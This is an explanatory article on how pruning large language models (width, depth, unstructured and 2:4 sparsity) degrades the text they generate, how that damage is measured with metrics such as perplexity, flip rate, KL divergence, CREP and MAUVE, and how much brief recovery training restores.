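# How pruning degrades the text large language models write, and how much brief recovery training restores

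## What pruning removes from a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and uses nearly all of them to calculate each new piece of text. Pruning makes the network smaller by deleting part of it after training. The idea is older than large language models (Yann LeCun and colleagues described a version in 1989) and is based on the observation that some parts of a trained network contribute little to its output. Researchers call the original network the dense model. They call the share they delete the pruning ratio, or sparsity when they delete individual weights.

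People prune models to save memory and time. LLaMA-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 6.74 billion parameters and takes about 12.6 GiB of memory on a graphics processor (GPU). *LLM-Pruner* (Ma, Fang and Wang, 2023) deleted 20% of those parameters. Memory use fell to 10.1 GiB, and the time to process a test corpus fell from 69 seconds to 59.

Quantization, which keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits, is a strong alternative to pruning. *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) compares the two on Llama-2-7B. Cutting each weight to 4 bits makes the model four times smaller and lowers its average accuracy from 54.6% to 53.6%. Zeroing half the weights makes it at most two times smaller and lowers accuracy to 48.6%. On these figures, pruning loses more accuracy than quantization to save the first few gigabytes. The argument for pruning is that it also reduces computation,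 and that engineers can apply both methods to the same model.

### How a model writes

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at any point in the stack is called the hidden state. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens through several parallel units called heads. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately through a large set of units called neurons. Each part adds its result to the incoming hidden state rather than replacing it.

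He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, set out the remaining steps. A final matrix W converts the last hidden state h into logits, z = Wh, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature T controls how strongly probability is concentrated on the tokens with the highest logits. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. The list of probabilities for all tokens in the vocabulary is the next-token distribution.

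A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least a threshold p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and uses them to draw a token at random. In the example above, with p = 0.9 and T = 1, the first two tokens hold 0.91 of the probability, so the rule drops the third and draws from the first two with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27.

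After choosing a token, a language model adds it to the text and runs again on the longer input, so each new token depends on the prompt and the model's own earlier choices. Once a pruned model picks a different token from the dense model, the two are continuing different texts. A multiple-choice test doesn't need this loop because the scorer can run the model once and compare the probabilities of A, B, C and D.

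### What each kind of pruning deletes

Unstructured pruning sets single weights to zero and leaves the shape of the network alone. The obvious rule is to zero the smallest weights, and it works badly on large language models. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a rule they named Wanda, which also takes account of what flows through each weight:

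Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the norm (the square root of the summed squares) of the values input j takes on a small text sample, the calibration data. For example, a neuron might have weights of 0.1 and 2 whose inputs have norms of 100 and 1. The scores are 10 and 2, so Wanda deletes the weight of 2. Pruning by weight size alone would delete the weight of 0.1, which contributes most of the neuron's output. Similar gaps occur in real models. In those above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few features of the hidden state are about 100 times larger than the rest.

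Wanda ranks the weights within each output row and zeroes the same share of every row. At 50% sparsity, it raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts existing text) from 5.68 to 7.26. Pruning by weight size alone raised perplexity to 17.29.

Scattered zeros rarely make a GPU faster, because the hardware fetches and multiplies numbers in regular blocks. NVIDIA's compromise is the 2:4 pattern, which Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues (2021) describe in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks*. In every group of four consecutive weights, at least two must be zero. The GPU stores only the other two, each with a two-bit tag for its position, so a group of 16-bit weights shrinks from 64 bits to 36, and matrix multiplication can run up to twice as fast.

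Width pruning removes whole attention heads or MLP neurons, which leaves smaller but otherwise ordinary matrices. Connected weights must be removed together. An MLP neuron, for example, has incoming weights in one matrix and outgoing weights in the next, and deleting only one side leaves the two matrices misaligned. LLM-Pruner finds these coupled groups automatically. When Ma and colleagues turned off the grouping and pruned each matrix by its own scores, perplexity was above 68,000, compared with 19 with grouping.

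To rank the groups, LLM-Pruner estimates how much the model's prediction error, the loss L, would change if a weight w became zero. The gradient ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight, so a first estimate is the gradient times the weight:

I = |(∂L/∂w) · w|

A weight's score is the weight multiplied by its gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01. A group's score is the sum of its weights' scores, and pruning removes the groups with the lowest scores. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as a weight shrinks to zero and that each weight is removed on its own. Neither assumption holds when a fifth of the network is removed at once. However, a version with a second-order term did barely better on LLaMA-7B, with an average accuracy before retraining of 56.8%, compared with 56.7% for the simpler version.

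Depth pruning removes entire layers. That this works at all follows from the addition mentioned earlier. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, write a layer as x + f(x), where x is the incoming hidden state and f(x) is what the layer adds. If f(x) is small beside x, the next layer receives almost the same input whether or not the layer is there. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, turned this into a score called Block Influence, which is one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input x and output y, averaged over many tokens:

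BI = 1 − average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers and enters a layer as (3, 4). If it leaves as (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and Block Influence is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If a different layer turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and Block Influence is 0.4. ShortGPT would delete the layer that scores 0.04 before the one that scores 0.4. Block Influence measures only the change in direction, so a layer that turned (3, 4) into (6, 8) would score zero despite doubling the vector.

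Most of the low scores fall in the middle and later layers, but the last layer is an exception. Removing that layer alone raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 7.60 to 13.37, and nearly all of the increase came from losing its MLP.

Expert pruning applies only to mixture-of-experts models, where a layer contains many alternative MLPs (experts) and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Deleting experts saves a lot of memory but little computation per token if the router still picks the same number of them. One common rule, REAP, scores an expert by the router's weight for it times the size of its output.

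Wanda (2023), LLM-Pruner (2023) and ShortGPT (2024) remain the usual reference points, although later methods improve on them. A 2026 analysis by He and colleagues used Wanda and ShortGPT. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues pruned with the gradient-times-weight score in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026), and Zhang, Yuan and colleagues used Block Influence in *ShortOPD* (2026).

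### Why equal ratios give unequal results

Two models pruned by the same percentage can differ widely in quality. Sun and colleagues used the pruning method Wanda to zero half the weights of LLaMA-7B in two ways. When the zeros could go anywhere within each row, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2%. Under the 2:4 pattern, which requires two zeros in every group of four weights, it fell to 48.5%, because a group with three important weights has to lose one of them.

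The number of layers removed can be a misleading measure of how much a model has been pruned, because layers differ in size. He et al. removed either eight attention layers (about 4% of the parameters) or eight MLP layers (about 20%) from Mistral-7B. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the score fell from 48.4 to 36.2 without the attention layers and to zero without the MLP layers.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Men and colleagues compared ShortGPT with LLM-Pruner on Llama-2-7B at a pruning ratio of about 27%, with no retraining. Across a mostly multiple-choice set of benchmarks, the ShortGPT model kept an average of 86% of the dense model's score, and the LLM-Pruner model kept 73%. But the ShortGPT model could no longer summarize. On XSum, where the model has to write a summary, it scored 0.7, compared with 11.5 for the LLM-Pruner model and 19.4 for the dense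 model.

Depth pruning has the advantage in speed because deleting a layer deletes every operation in it. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.56 times with 37.5% of the layers removed, close to the 1.6 times expected if running time fell in proportion to the layers removed. But the speedup depends on the serving set-up. Men and colleagues measured only 1.19 times after removing 9 of 32 layers from a quantized Llama-2-7B.

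Width pruning keeps every layer, so the model still spends a fixed time starting each layer's operations. In *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026), a model for images and text took 80.7 milliseconds after 30% depth pruning and 84.4 after 30% width pruning, although width pruning preserved reasoning better. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found a larger gap, with width methods at 50% sparsity generating text only as fast as depth pruning at 34% to 45%. Width pruning can even slow a model down, as in *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025), where a pruned Llama-3.2-1B used 17.2% less energy per token but took 12.7% longer on single requests.

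The measured speedup from the 2:4 pattern also falls short of its headline figure. Sun and colleagues measured speedups of about 1.6 times on individual matrix multiplications in LLaMA-65B, but 1.24 times end to end for LLaMA-7B.

### Calibrate, prune, recover

Most pruning projects follow the same sequence. In a calibration run, researchers pass a little text through the dense model to collect the input norms, gradients or hidden states that the selection rule needs. Wanda used 128 sequences of web text, and LLM-Pruner used ten passages of 128 tokens each. Researchers then apply the rule to choose what to delete. Finally, they use recovery training, which Gromov and colleagues call "healing", to regain some of the lost quality.

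The simplest form of recovery is supervised fine-tuning, in which the pruned model trains on fixed example texts. To reduce the computing resources this takes, many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After width or depth pruning, engineers can merge the product into the original matrix without making the model larger. After unstructured pruning, merging would replace the zeros with nonzero values, so the added matrices have to stay separate.

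Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. In token-level distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens, not just from a single correct token. Zhang and colleagues use the dense model as the teacher for its own pruned version, while Salim and colleagues use a larger model from a different family.

Recovery training is short compared with the original training. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models on about 50,000 instruction examples in three hours on one GPU. Gromov and colleagues used at most 328 million tokens, less than 0.02% of the more than 2 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 2.

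## How the quality of generated text is measured

Researchers usually start with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. For a text of N tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity (lower is better) is 1/0.25 = 4, the same as for a model that gives four tokens equal probability at every step.

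When researchers measure perplexity, they have the model predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. They call this teacher forcing. In normal use, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, so perplexity can miss repetition loops entirely. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) removed 25% of the width of Llama-3.1-8B and retrained it in several ways. One version had a perplexity of 21.7 and got stuck repeating itself in 7.3% of its texts. Another had a slightly worse perplexity, 22.3, but got stuck in only 1.7%.

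Multiple-choice tests have the same limitation, because the model never has to continue from its own output. This is true even when the scorer compares the probabilities of full answer texts instead of letters, because the test supplies those texts. The scorer also checks only whether the right answer is more probable than the wrong ones. If a pruned model gives the right letter a probability of 0.05 and each of the three wrong letters 0.02, the answer counts as correct, even though 89% of the probability is on tokens that aren't answer letters.

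In *Compressing LLMs* (2023), Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues gave an early warning about relying on perplexity. They pruned Vicuna, a family of chatbots built on LLaMA, without retraining it. They used pruning by weight size, Wanda, and SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. They then tested the models on a collection of tasks called LLM-KICK, and accepted a pruned model on a task if it lost no more than 5% of the dense model's performance.

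Perplexity hardly changed up to 45–60% sparsity. On FreebaseQA, where the model has to write out a fact, every method failed the 5% standard by 30–35% sparsity, and scores then fell steeply. Scores fell more gradually on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering more than 50 subjects, which Jaiswal and colleagues attribute to selecting an answer being easier. But the two tests also use different questions, so only a test with the same questions in both formats can isolate the effect of the format.

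The results also depended on whether the prompt supplied the facts, so a pruned model can pass one writing test and fail another at the same sparsity. In open-ended conversation, where GPT-4 scored the answers, pruned Vicuna-7B met the standard only up to about 25% sparsity, and pruned models used fewer distinct tokens. When the prompt included documents containing the answer, Vicuna-7B met the standard up to about 40% and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. Summaries of news articles also held up well.

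### Distance from the dense model

Accuracy and perplexity are averages, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, argued that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, and proposed measuring how far the two differ. Their simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse. If 10 answers in 100 become wrong and 10 others become right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 20%.

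Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy mostly changed by less than 2 percentage points, but flips (answers that changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse) reached 13.6%. Similarly, when Dutta and colleagues dropped the last layers of Llama-2-13B or pruned it with Wanda, flips on MMLU rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

Gains and losses balance, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right, because a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Wrong answers change more easily because the model's top two options are closer in probability. In the chat version of Llama-2-13B, the gap between the top two MMLU options averaged 0.44 when the model was wrong and 0.72 when it was right.

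Other measures compare the full next-token distributions. With P for the dense model and Q for the compressed one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation at one position are:

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵥ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v))

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Suppose the dense model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pruned model gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Total variation is ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2, which is the share of probability that has moved. KL divergence is 0.6 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) + 0 = 0.09. The most probable token has also changed from the first to the second, so greedy decoding would produce different text.

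Flips and KL divergence ranked the quantized models that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.981. To show how perplexity could miss a large change, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2-13B. KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67, and the share of tokens in a test text that matched the model's first choice fell from 61.3% to 21.5%, while perplexity stayed at 5.70. This demonstration overstates the problem, because perplexity can stay constant only if the noisy probabilities are not rescaled to sum to one. A real model's softmax always rescales them, so damage that severe would normally show up in perplexity.

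Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined the relationship between flips and total variation much more closely, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Here a flip is a position in a text where the most probable next token changes, rather than a changed answer to a question. The flip rate was almost equal to total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of cases between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.10 therefore means that roughly one token choice in ten has changed.

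KL divergence is harder to interpret. For small changes, the number of flips grows in proportion to the square root of KL divergence, but the ratio between them varied fourfold across models and texts. Most of that variation comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01, but the average square root is 0.1 in the first and 0.05 in the second, so the first should have about twice as many flips.

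KL divergence tracks flip rate less reliably when comparing results from different papers, which may use different models and texts. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two came from different original models and were measured on different texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of pairs, and the lower total variation in 1%. When they were copies of the same model measured on the same text, KL divergence got the order wrong in only 0.2% of pairs.

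An older proposal used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The divergence equals 0.023 in the three-token example. In *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance*, Khanal and Capone (2024) compared it with GPT-4's ratings of answers from pruned versions of Llama-2-7B. As sparsity rose, the ratings fell and the divergence grew, while perplexity stayed nearly flat up to 50% sparsity. At 50%, SparseGPT had raised perplexity by 1.4% and Wanda by 6.5%, but exact matches with the reference answers had fallen by 65% and 84%. The dense model matched only 2.4% of the answers, so these large relative drops are small in absolute terms. F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell by 34% and 44%. Khanal and Capone found the results beyond 50% sparsity inconclusive.

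How far pruning moves a model from the dense original doesn't reliably show how much quality it loses. Khanal and Capone found that SparseGPT moved the model further than Wanda did, yet at 50% sparsity the SparseGPT model had the better task scores. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on math problems and nearly the same flip rate. The one pruned by weight size lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the one pruned with Wanda gained 4.8. Felicio measured everything under teacher forcing, so the figures don't show how changed tokens compound as a model writes. Researchers can measure that only by letting the model generate its own text.

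### Counting repetition

The simplest measures of generated text count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Distinct-n is the share of them that are different from one another, and n-gram repetition is the remainder:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams) / (total number of n-grams)

n-gram repetition = 100 × (1 − distinct-n), averaged over texts

If each word is one token, "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat" contains eight 2-grams, of which three are different. Its distinct-2 is 3/8 = 0.375, and its 2-gram repetition is 1 − 0.375 = 62.5%.

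Ordinary writing repeats itself too, so the best repetition score is above zero. Lee and colleagues measured 3-gram repetition of 2.6% in Wikipedia articles and 13.3% in the output of a pruned Llama-3.1-8B after distillation. Their least repetitive version of Llama-2-13B scored 2.2%, which is already below the Wikipedia figure, so reducing its repetition further would not bring it closer to human writing.

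Output length distorts these scores. Imagine drawing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. A hundred draws give about 95 different tokens, so distinct-1 is 0.95. A thousand draws give about 632, and distinct-1 falls to 0.63, although the process hasn't changed. Lee and colleagues therefore used a corrected measure, EAD, for answers of varying length. It divides the number of different tokens, U, by the number to expect from C random draws out of an effective vocabulary of V tokens:

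EAD = U / (V(1 − (1 − 1/V)ᶜ))

Random tokens score about 1 under this formula, so a model that produces incoherent text gets a higher diversity score than one that writes good prose. This is why distinct-2 can rise again under heavy pruning.

Self-BLEU looks for repetition between texts. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. With pₙ for the share of matching n-grams and b for a penalty on short texts, the usual form is:

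BLEU = b × exp(¼ Σₙ₌₁⁴ log pₙ)

Self-BLEU scores each generated text against all the others and takes the average, so a high value means the texts resemble one another. It can overlook repetition within a text. If one output repeats a sentence about a cemetery and another repeats a sentence about football, they share few n-grams and count as diverse.

Lee and colleagues designed the coverage-based repetition rate, CREP, to catch such loops. For a phrase r of n tokens in a text of T tokens, coverage is the share of the text that the phrase takes up:

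coverage(r) = n × (number of times r occurs) / T

A text's coverage is the largest share of its tokens taken up by any one repeated phrase, and CREP is the percentage of texts whose coverage reaches a threshold. Lee and colleagues checked phrases of 4 to 16 tokens and set the threshold at 30%. A 6-token phrase that occurs 8 times in 100 tokens covers 6 × 8 / 100 = 48%, so the text counts as degenerate. If the phrase occurred only 4 times, it would cover 24% and the text would not count as degenerate. Their program differs slightly from this formula. It uses the spacing between repeats to reconstruct the full repeated segment, then measures how much of the remaining text that segment covers.

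CREP is a yes-or-no count, so a text that is half loop counts the same as one that is nearly all loop. The result also depends on the length limit. If a 6-token phrase starts to loop after token 80 of a 100-token output, only three copies fit and the text passes, but it would have failed if the output had been longer.

The decoding rule can affect repetition more than pruning does. After fine-tuning, a width-pruned Llama model produced repetitive text in 12.4% of cases with nucleus sampling and 63.1% with greedy decoding. The dense model's figures were 5.9% and 26.6%. Comparing the pruned model under sampling with the dense model under greedy decoding would make pruning appear to reduce repetition.

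### Comparing outputs with human text

MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, used a language model to turn each text into a vector and sorted all the vectors into 500 clusters. The shares of human and generated texts in each cluster form two distributions, P and Q. MAUVE then mixes them in every proportion λ between 0 and 1 and plots a point for each mixture:

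R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

point = (exp(−c · KL(Q‖R)), exp(−c · KL(P‖R)))

The constant c, usually 5, sets the scale. The first coordinate falls when the model writes text that people wouldn't, and the second when it doesn't write text that people would. MAUVE is the area under the curve and reaches 1 when the two distributions match. For web text written by GPT-2, MAUVE was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with unrestricted sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling.

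Pillutla and colleagues asked 214 crowd workers which of two continuations seemed more natural. Across eight GPT-2 settings, MAUVE had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how human-like the workers found the text. The correlation was 0.74 for Distinct-4, 0.60 for Self-BLEU and −0.17 for a repetition rate. The repetition result is weak evidence against counting repetition, because all eight settings used sampling and would have produced few loops.

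Pruned models are a harder test for MAUVE, which can miss loops in their text. Lee and colleagues retrained a pruned Llama-3.1-8B with two methods and got a MAUVE of 0.73 both times, but CREP was 6.7% for one and 0.6% for the other. MAUVE compares overall distributions, and a few looping texts in every hundred hardly change them.

BERTScore compares a generated text with one reference answer. A smaller language model, BERT, turns every token into a vector that reflects its context, and each token is paired with the most similar one in the other text:

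precision = average over generated tokens of the highest cosine similarity to any reference token

recall = average over reference tokens of the highest cosine similarity to any generated token

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Rephrased answers can get a high BERTScore, but so can repetitive ones, because every copy of a relevant sentence matches the reference equally well. In Lee and colleagues' test on written instructions, ten versions of a pruned model all had a BERTScore between 0.48 and 0.50, while their CREP ranged from 0.2% to 3.1%.

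Some researchers measure fluency by having a second model calculate the perplexity of the generated text. This measure is easy to game. Pillutla and colleagues built texts that began with random tokens and continued with tokens chosen to bring the perplexity to the human level. The perplexity of these texts differed from that of human text by only 0.05, compared with 1.54 for nucleus sampling. The nonsense scored only 0.06 on MAUVE, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for text that more closely resembles human writing. Perplexity can also differ from readers' judgments in ordinary use. In *LingGen* (2024), the system that people rated most fluent did not have the lowest perplexity.

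A composite score can hide the problem further. In *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models*, Chhawri, Mahadik and Rooj (2025) combined pruning, distillation and quantization on Qwen2.5-3B in six different orders. In three of these, a language model's rating of the compressed model's answers fell from 0.83 to between 0.06 and 0.15. Yet a "clarity" score, which averaged fluency, similarity to the context and ease of reading, fell only from 0.54 to between 0.50 and 0.52. One cause may be the fluency formula, 1 − 1/(1 + log₂ perplexity). As printed, it gives 0.67 at a perplexity of 4 and 0.91 at 1,024, so less predictable text counts as more fluent.

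### Tests, stopping and judges

Some outputs have an objective test. For computer code, researchers run the program. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them pass, pass@k estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts would pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 passes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. Pass@k with a high k can hide a decline in pass@1, which is the success rate for a user who asks once.

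The termination rate is the share of outputs in which the model itself ends the text before reaching the length limit:

termination rate = 100 × (outputs that end on their own) / (all outputs)

The share of outputs that end before the length limit helps detect loops that would otherwise run until the limit, but it depends on where researchers set that limit. A model that stops after one word also scores 100%, so this measure is useful only alongside one that checks whether the answer was right.

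For open-ended writing, many studies use a language model as a judge, either to score each text or to choose between two. The results depend heavily on the judge's instructions. For example, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a fluency scale from 0 for word salad to 4 for flawless English and tells the judge to ignore facts and relevance, so a confident falsehood could score 4.

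LLM judges also use scales differently from people. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), humans gave the top fluency mark to 88% of a set of summaries, while Llama-3.1 gave it to 9%. Gemini Flash gave it to 1%, then to 68% after seeing four examples. Scores from different judges or prompts are therefore not comparable, even on the same scale. Agreement on individual texts can also be weak. In *Frankentext* (2025), correlations between a model's preferences among stories and people's preferences ranged from 0.22 to 0.41.

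A judge can rank two models differently depending on which quality it rates. In Chhawri and colleagues' tests, a model pruned before distillation scored higher than one distilled first on correctness and relevance (0.73 to 0.64) but lower on following the prompt (0.30 to 0.48). A judge's overall preference can also fail to reflect a difference in looping. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B that looped in 7.3% and 1.7% of texts (their CREP rates). Each won 40.1% of the judge's comparisons, and the rest were ties. The judge may have been right, since the difference in looping affects fewer than 6 texts in 100 and other faults could outweigh it, but a judge's average can't replace a direct count of loops.

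Jaiswal and colleagues, Khanal and Capone, and Lee and colleagues all used language models instead of human readers to judge their pruned models' writing. Dutta and colleagues read outputs themselves, but from quantized models. GPT-4 had scored a 4-bit Llama-2-70B only 0.4 points out of 10 below the original, but when they read the answers, they found that the quantized model often ignored instructions, made more mistakes and rambled. They chose the examples and knew which model had written each one, so their reading is less reliable than a blind comparison, but they found faults that the average score had made look minor.

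## What happens to the text as more is removed

Light pruning often makes no visible difference to what a model writes. Heavier pruning makes the model repeat itself, and still heavier pruning turns its output into noise. In *ShortOPD*, Zhang and colleagues traced this progression by deleting layers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 36-layer chat model, without retraining it. They deleted the layers with the lowest Block Influence first and had each version answer the same 192 math, code and open-ended prompts.

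### From loops to noise

The program that counts loops checks how each output ends. It takes up to 512 tokens from the end and compares each token with the one p places earlier, for every p from 1 to 10. In "the cat sat the cat sat the cat sat", every word from the fourth onward matches the word three places back, so the program finds a loop with a period of three. A loop counts if the repetitive stretch is at least 128 tokens long and continues to the end of the output, with at least 90% of the comparisons matching. In a short output, 64 tokens are enough if they make up 30% of it.

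The share of outputs ending in a loop rose steadily until about 12 layers had been removed. With nine layers removed, a quarter of the model's layers, 84% of outputs ended in a loop. Distinct-2, a measure of variety, fell over the same range.

Once about 13 layers had been removed, both trends reversed. The repetition rate fell sharply and distinct-2 rose back toward the level of random text, because the model was now producing unrelated tokens and could no longer sustain a loop. Judged by these two scores alone, it would seem to have improved. With 35 or 36 layers removed, almost nothing remained between input and output, and the model repeated a single token, which brought the repetition rate to 100%.

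The sample outputs illustrate the stages. Given a word problem about post-it notes, the full model opens with "Let's solve this step by step" and lists the given facts. With a quarter of the layers removed, the output starts with "Reason step step:" and then repeats the word "step", apparently a remnant of the usual opening. After deeper pruning, the output consists of word fragments, a run of capital Cs, the words "Spain possessions JSON", stray punctuation and a scrap of code.

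The program misses loops in which the repeated sequence is longer than 10 tokens, such as a 15-word sentence, so the true rate of looping at nine layers may be above 84%. The turning point at 12 or 13 layers comes from only one model and one order of deletion. The first nine layers removed were the 26th to the 34th, a single block near the end of the stack.

Quality falls well before repetitive loops dominate the text. With four layers gone, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score dropped from 88.1% to 49.0% on the math problems of GSM8K and from 75.0% to 2.7% on HumanEval, where the model writes short Python programs. With nine layers gone, the scores were 1.1% and zero. Repetition and task scores don't always change together. When *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested the removal of single layers, removing one of Mistral's layers sharply increased repetition without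 a matching drop in its scores.

### Four layers or eight

The text can break down abruptly. He et al. gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The full model calculated 24 for May and 72 in total. The researchers then removed either the attention part or the MLP part of several layers.

The model still reached 72, in nearly the same words as before, with four attention layers or four MLP layers removed. With eight attention layers removed, its answer started to define a quantity, introduced someone called Alicia who isn't in the problem, and then turned into capital letters, code symbols and long strings of digits. With eight MLP layers removed, the answer began sensibly with a plan to calculate the total, but became ungrammatical and ended in "your and your and your".

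This one problem is not enough to locate a threshold between four and eight. It shows that a model can produce noise before losing a large share of its parameters, since attention layers are much smaller than MLP layers.

### Which abilities fail first

Salim and colleagues applied width pruning to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at ratios from 10% to 70% and compared three groups of abilities.

Instruction-following deteriorated first. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit instructions, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.41 at a pruning ratio of 30%. By then the model had also largely lost the ability to write JSON (a structured data format) that matched a required template. Knowledge and commonsense reasoning declined roughly linearly, with more than half the original accuracy left at a pruning ratio of 50%. Perplexity and other measures of basic language modeling were the last to deteriorate.

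Part of this order probably comes from the tests themselves. IFEval and the JSON test require the model to write, while the knowledge tests supply the possible answers and the perplexity tests supply the whole text. Guessing also keeps multiple-choice scores well above zero. In a separate set of runs by Salim and colleagues, average accuracy on MMLU and ARC, a school science test, fell from 54.5% to between 28% and 30% at a pruning ratio of 50%. The remaining accuracy is more than half the original, but guessing among four options would give 25%.

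Instruction-following failed first among the abilities in the original comparison, but written math, which was not in any of the three groups, can fail even earlier. In the separate runs, one version of the model fell from 72.3% to 18.7% on GSM8K after losing 10% of its width, while its IFEval score fell only from 0.76 to 0.70.

Salim and colleagues also asked how often a wrong answer came from a breakdown of the text rather than a mistake in reasoning. They called an answer degenerate if one three-word phrase filled more than half of it, or if a standard compression program could shrink it to less than 30% of its size, which is a sign of repetition. On GSM8K, degenerate answers rose from 0.3% in the dense model to 27% at a pruning ratio of 50%. On IFEval, they rose from 9.2% to between 50% and 70%. The dense model's figure is higher on IFEval because lists and JSON also compress well.

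They conclude that much of the lost accuracy reflects a failure to respond coherently rather than a loss of knowledge. The evidence for this is stronger on IFEval than on GSM8K, where degenerate answers made up only 30% of the failures at that ratio. Many of the other GSM8K failures were probably ordinary wrong answers, though some may have been incoherent text, since random tokens compress badly and would escape both checks.

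One of their samples shows the two problems overlapping. Asked for the age of a man who is 32, the half-pruned model wrote a long sum beginning 30 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5, gave the total as 9, and repeated the sentence. It then stated its wrong answer, 9, in exactly the format that GSM8K uses.

### Zeroing single weights

Unstructured pruning usually leaves text readable at much higher ratios. Jaiswal and colleagues had GPT-4 score how well Vicuna-7B answered instructions. The dense model scored 7.76 out of 10, and pruning with Wanda lowered this to 7.20 at 30% sparsity and 6.84 at 50%. The choice of method mattered little at low sparsity but a great deal at 50%, where the model scored 6.21 when pruned with SparseGPT and 3.31 when pruned by weight size.

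*Sparsity Limit to Prune Large Language Models for on-Device AI Assistants* (2024) used Wanda to prune Llama-2-7B to higher sparsities. Perplexity rose slowly from 5.1 to about 10 at 60% sparsity, then grew exponentially. At 60%, the model could still write fluent answers about Boston and the Python language, but with false details, such as crediting Python to "Guido van Rosenberg" instead of Guido van Rossum. ChatGPT rated both answers only one point below the dense model's. Two answers are weak evidence, though, and the same pruned model sometimes produced meaningless sentences, repeated tokens or mixed languages.

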